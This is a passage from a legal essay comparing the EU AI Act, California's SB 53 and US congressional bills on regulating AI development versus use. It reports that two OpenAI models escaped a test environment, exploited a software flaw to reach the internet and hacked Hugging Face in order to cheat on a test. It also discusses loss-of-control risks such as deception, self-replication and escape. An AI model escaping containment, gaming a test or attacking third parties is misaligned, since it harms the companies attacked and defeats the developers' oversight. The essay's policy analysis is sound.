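The European Commission published its draft of an AI law on 21 April 2021, two years after Gaede's book appeared. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. *Der EU-Kommissionsvorschlag einer Verordnung für künstliche Intelligenz aus rechts- und kriminalpolitischer Perspektive* (Engelhard and Schiemann 2022) describes its four categories: prohibited practices (such as social scoring by public authorities), high-risk systems, systems that mainly had to be transparent, and systems of minimal risk. Software for sorting job applications was high-risk because of how it could affect applicants, while a far more capable program with no listed use could fall into the lowest category.

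Engelhard and Schiemann also point out that the draft made providers responsible, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed, so its duties began when a system was created, unlike those of EU data protection law. A company that wanted to sell hiring software would have had to choose its training data carefully and document the design long before the first sale. But it would have had these duties because of the software's intended use. If it had built the same software and then neither sold nor used it, it would have had no duties under the draft. The draft therefore regulated the application of AI, though it affected development considerably.

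General models did not fit well into this scheme. A language model can write poems, sort applications or control a robot, so nobody can assign it to a category until someone builds a product on it. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made this gap hard to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", on which other companies build their products. Negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states then worked on stricter rules for more powerful models.

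### The dispute over whether danger comes only from use

In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a joint paper, which Reuters made public in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and insisted that the AI Act regulated the application of AI and not the technology. They argued that the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that, under their proposal, developers would have published data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies.

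This is close to a direct denial of Gaede's argument. Schwartmann (2023), in *Strategien und Techniken zur Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, collected the arguments on each side for a conference of German lawyers. One was that the maker of a hammer is not responsible when somebody uses it to commit murder. Another was that nobody can train a foundation model so well that it never produces anything unlawful.

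The comparison with a hammer works well for many harms. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans to women, the bank knows what it is doing and can stop most easily. The comparison works less well when hundreds of companies build on a model with the same hidden defect, because each would have to find the defect without having seen the training data. Schwartmann lists a similar reply, that the law can protect people only if it assigns responsibility along the whole chain from model to product. That reply is sensible, but it still concerns harm that reaches people through a product.

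The more important reply to Gaede's argument is that some harm can occur before a product exists. The European Union (2024) states in the preamble to the final Act that systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model". At the time, this was largely a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, exploited an unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without a request from any customer. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models did this to cheat on a test, and calls it the first documented case of its kind.

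The three governments could answer that testing a model is also using it. But if "use" includes what a developer does with a model in its own laboratory, a law on use would have to apply to developers before they release the model, which is most of what supporters of development regulation want.

The governments' motives were partly economic. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, described pressure from domestic AI companies, and the blog named Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France. This pressure helps explain the timing of the objection but doesn't refute it. The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the graduated scheme but weakened the rules, and in December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The three governments got a code, but it is a way of complying with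 the law, which the AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces.

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

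The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a provider can try to show that a larger one is, as an exception, harmless. This threshold can be changed, but it is still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

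Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. But a developer can calculate the figure before anyone knows what the model can do. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or the provider learning that it will. Developers reserve computers long in advance, so they will often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

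Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, expressly including those that stem from development, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and attack.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, deals with loss of control directly. It lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Signatories must always assess this risk, along with risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and may continue developing or releasing a model only if its risks stay within that limit.

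On paper, the Code can require a company to stop development, which is closer to Gaede's demand than anything in the 2021 draft. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can object to them. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's summary of these duties also includes measures against loss of human control.

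The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, which seems few for supervising the world's largest AI companies.

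Meanwhile, EU legislators postponed much of the older, use-based part of the law. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not roll back the duties for general-purpose models, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The EU can therefore enforce its rules on these models well over a year before its main rules on high-risk uses apply.

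### The exemption for research and development

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. It separately exempts models and systems that serve only scientific research. In the preamble, the legislators justify these exemptions by the need to respect freedom of science and support innovation. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release.

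These exemptions are hard to reconcile with a duty to reduce risks that stem from development. On a narrow reading, a provider has no duties until it releases the model, and then must show that it dealt with the risks that arose earlier. The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. In its guidelines of July 2025, it treats the main training run as the start of a model's life and expects providers to manage risks from then on. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

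Even on the broad reading, the duties in the AI Act depend on a connection with the EU market. A company that trained a huge model in Europe purely as an experiment, and never released or used it, would probably have no duties under the Act. The laboratory duties in the German Genetic Engineering Act do not depend on a market. The AI Act also does not require anyone to obtain permission before training. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers cover models on the market and would be of little use against a system that had already escaped from a laboratory.

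### A worked example

The following case is illustrative. A company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter and token, two for producing a prediction and four for correcting the parameters afterwards:

400 billion × 15 trillion × 6 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

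This is 3.6 times the EU threshold. The run crosses the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, when it is 28% complete.

The company plans to sell the model in the EU and knows before the run starts that it will cross the threshold. On the Commission's reading, it should notify the AI Office within two weeks of knowing this and begin assessing risks while the model trains. The company could argue that the exemption for development frees it from both duties until release, but under either reading it can start the run without permission.

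Next, the company's engineers use the finished model for several months to write software. The preamble to the Act contains an exception for models that a provider uses only in certain internal processes, but the European Commission considers that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On that view, internal use would trigger the duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The case is harder if the engineers use the model mainly to develop its successor. They could call this research, but a company that intends to sell the model will struggle to show that the model serves research alone.

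Every duty for such models clearly applies at release. A carmaker or bank that later builds one into a product may have further duties under the rules for that use.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, would not cover this model. Its main duties concern "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. To reach that threshold, the company would have to train the same model on almost 42 trillion tokens.

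Above that threshold, SB 53 is in one respect closer to development regulation than the EU's Act. It treats a company as a frontier developer once the company has begun training such a model, even if it never sells the model. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control. The plan must cover risks from using its models internally, and the company must regularly send California's emergency office summaries of its assessments of those internal risks. Before release, the company must publish a report on the model, but the law does not require state approval for training or release. It relies mainly on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

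### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would regulate both "development and deployment", with duties that increase with the size of the developer. These include risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Containment rules would be a fairly pure case of development regulation, since they would apply to models still being tested.

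*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in October, when Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers.

Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check models and report an imminent risk within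 72 hours, but they would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but critics note that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, and this could end California's reports on internal use unless Congress replaced them. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

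The imminence requirement rules out precautionary action, and it fits loss of control particularly badly. A deceptive model may give no sign that it is about to escape. By the time the Commerce Department could prove in court that an escape was imminent, an order might prevent little.

### Gaede's influence and the question of moral status

Like Gaede's proposal, these laws place duties on developers and treat loss of control as a matter for legislation. None of them forbids building strong AI or requires a permit for it, so a developer can still lawfully begin work on a superintelligence. No known source shows that Gaede influenced any of them. Engelhard and Schiemann trace the 2021 draft to the Commission's expert group, its white paper of February 2020 and more than 1,500 contributions to the discussion that followed. The rules for general-purpose models came later and probably owe more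 to the spread of language models than to Gaede's book. The German government opposed binding rules for such models four years after the book appeared.

None of the laws and bills appears to address the moral status of AI. The AI Act defines systemic risk by effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and SB 53 covers deaths, injuries and damage to property. A model's suffering during training would not trigger a duty under either law. Thresholds based on computation would also miss the small conscious robot that Metzinger's moratorium would forbid. The omission may have begun with the expert group whose work contributed to the 2021 draft, since Metzinger, a former member, says the group had already dropped the topic.

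Some American states have legislated on the legal status of AI rather than its development. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws govern how the state must treat an AI system once it exists, but leave developers free to build one that might have a claim to better treatment.
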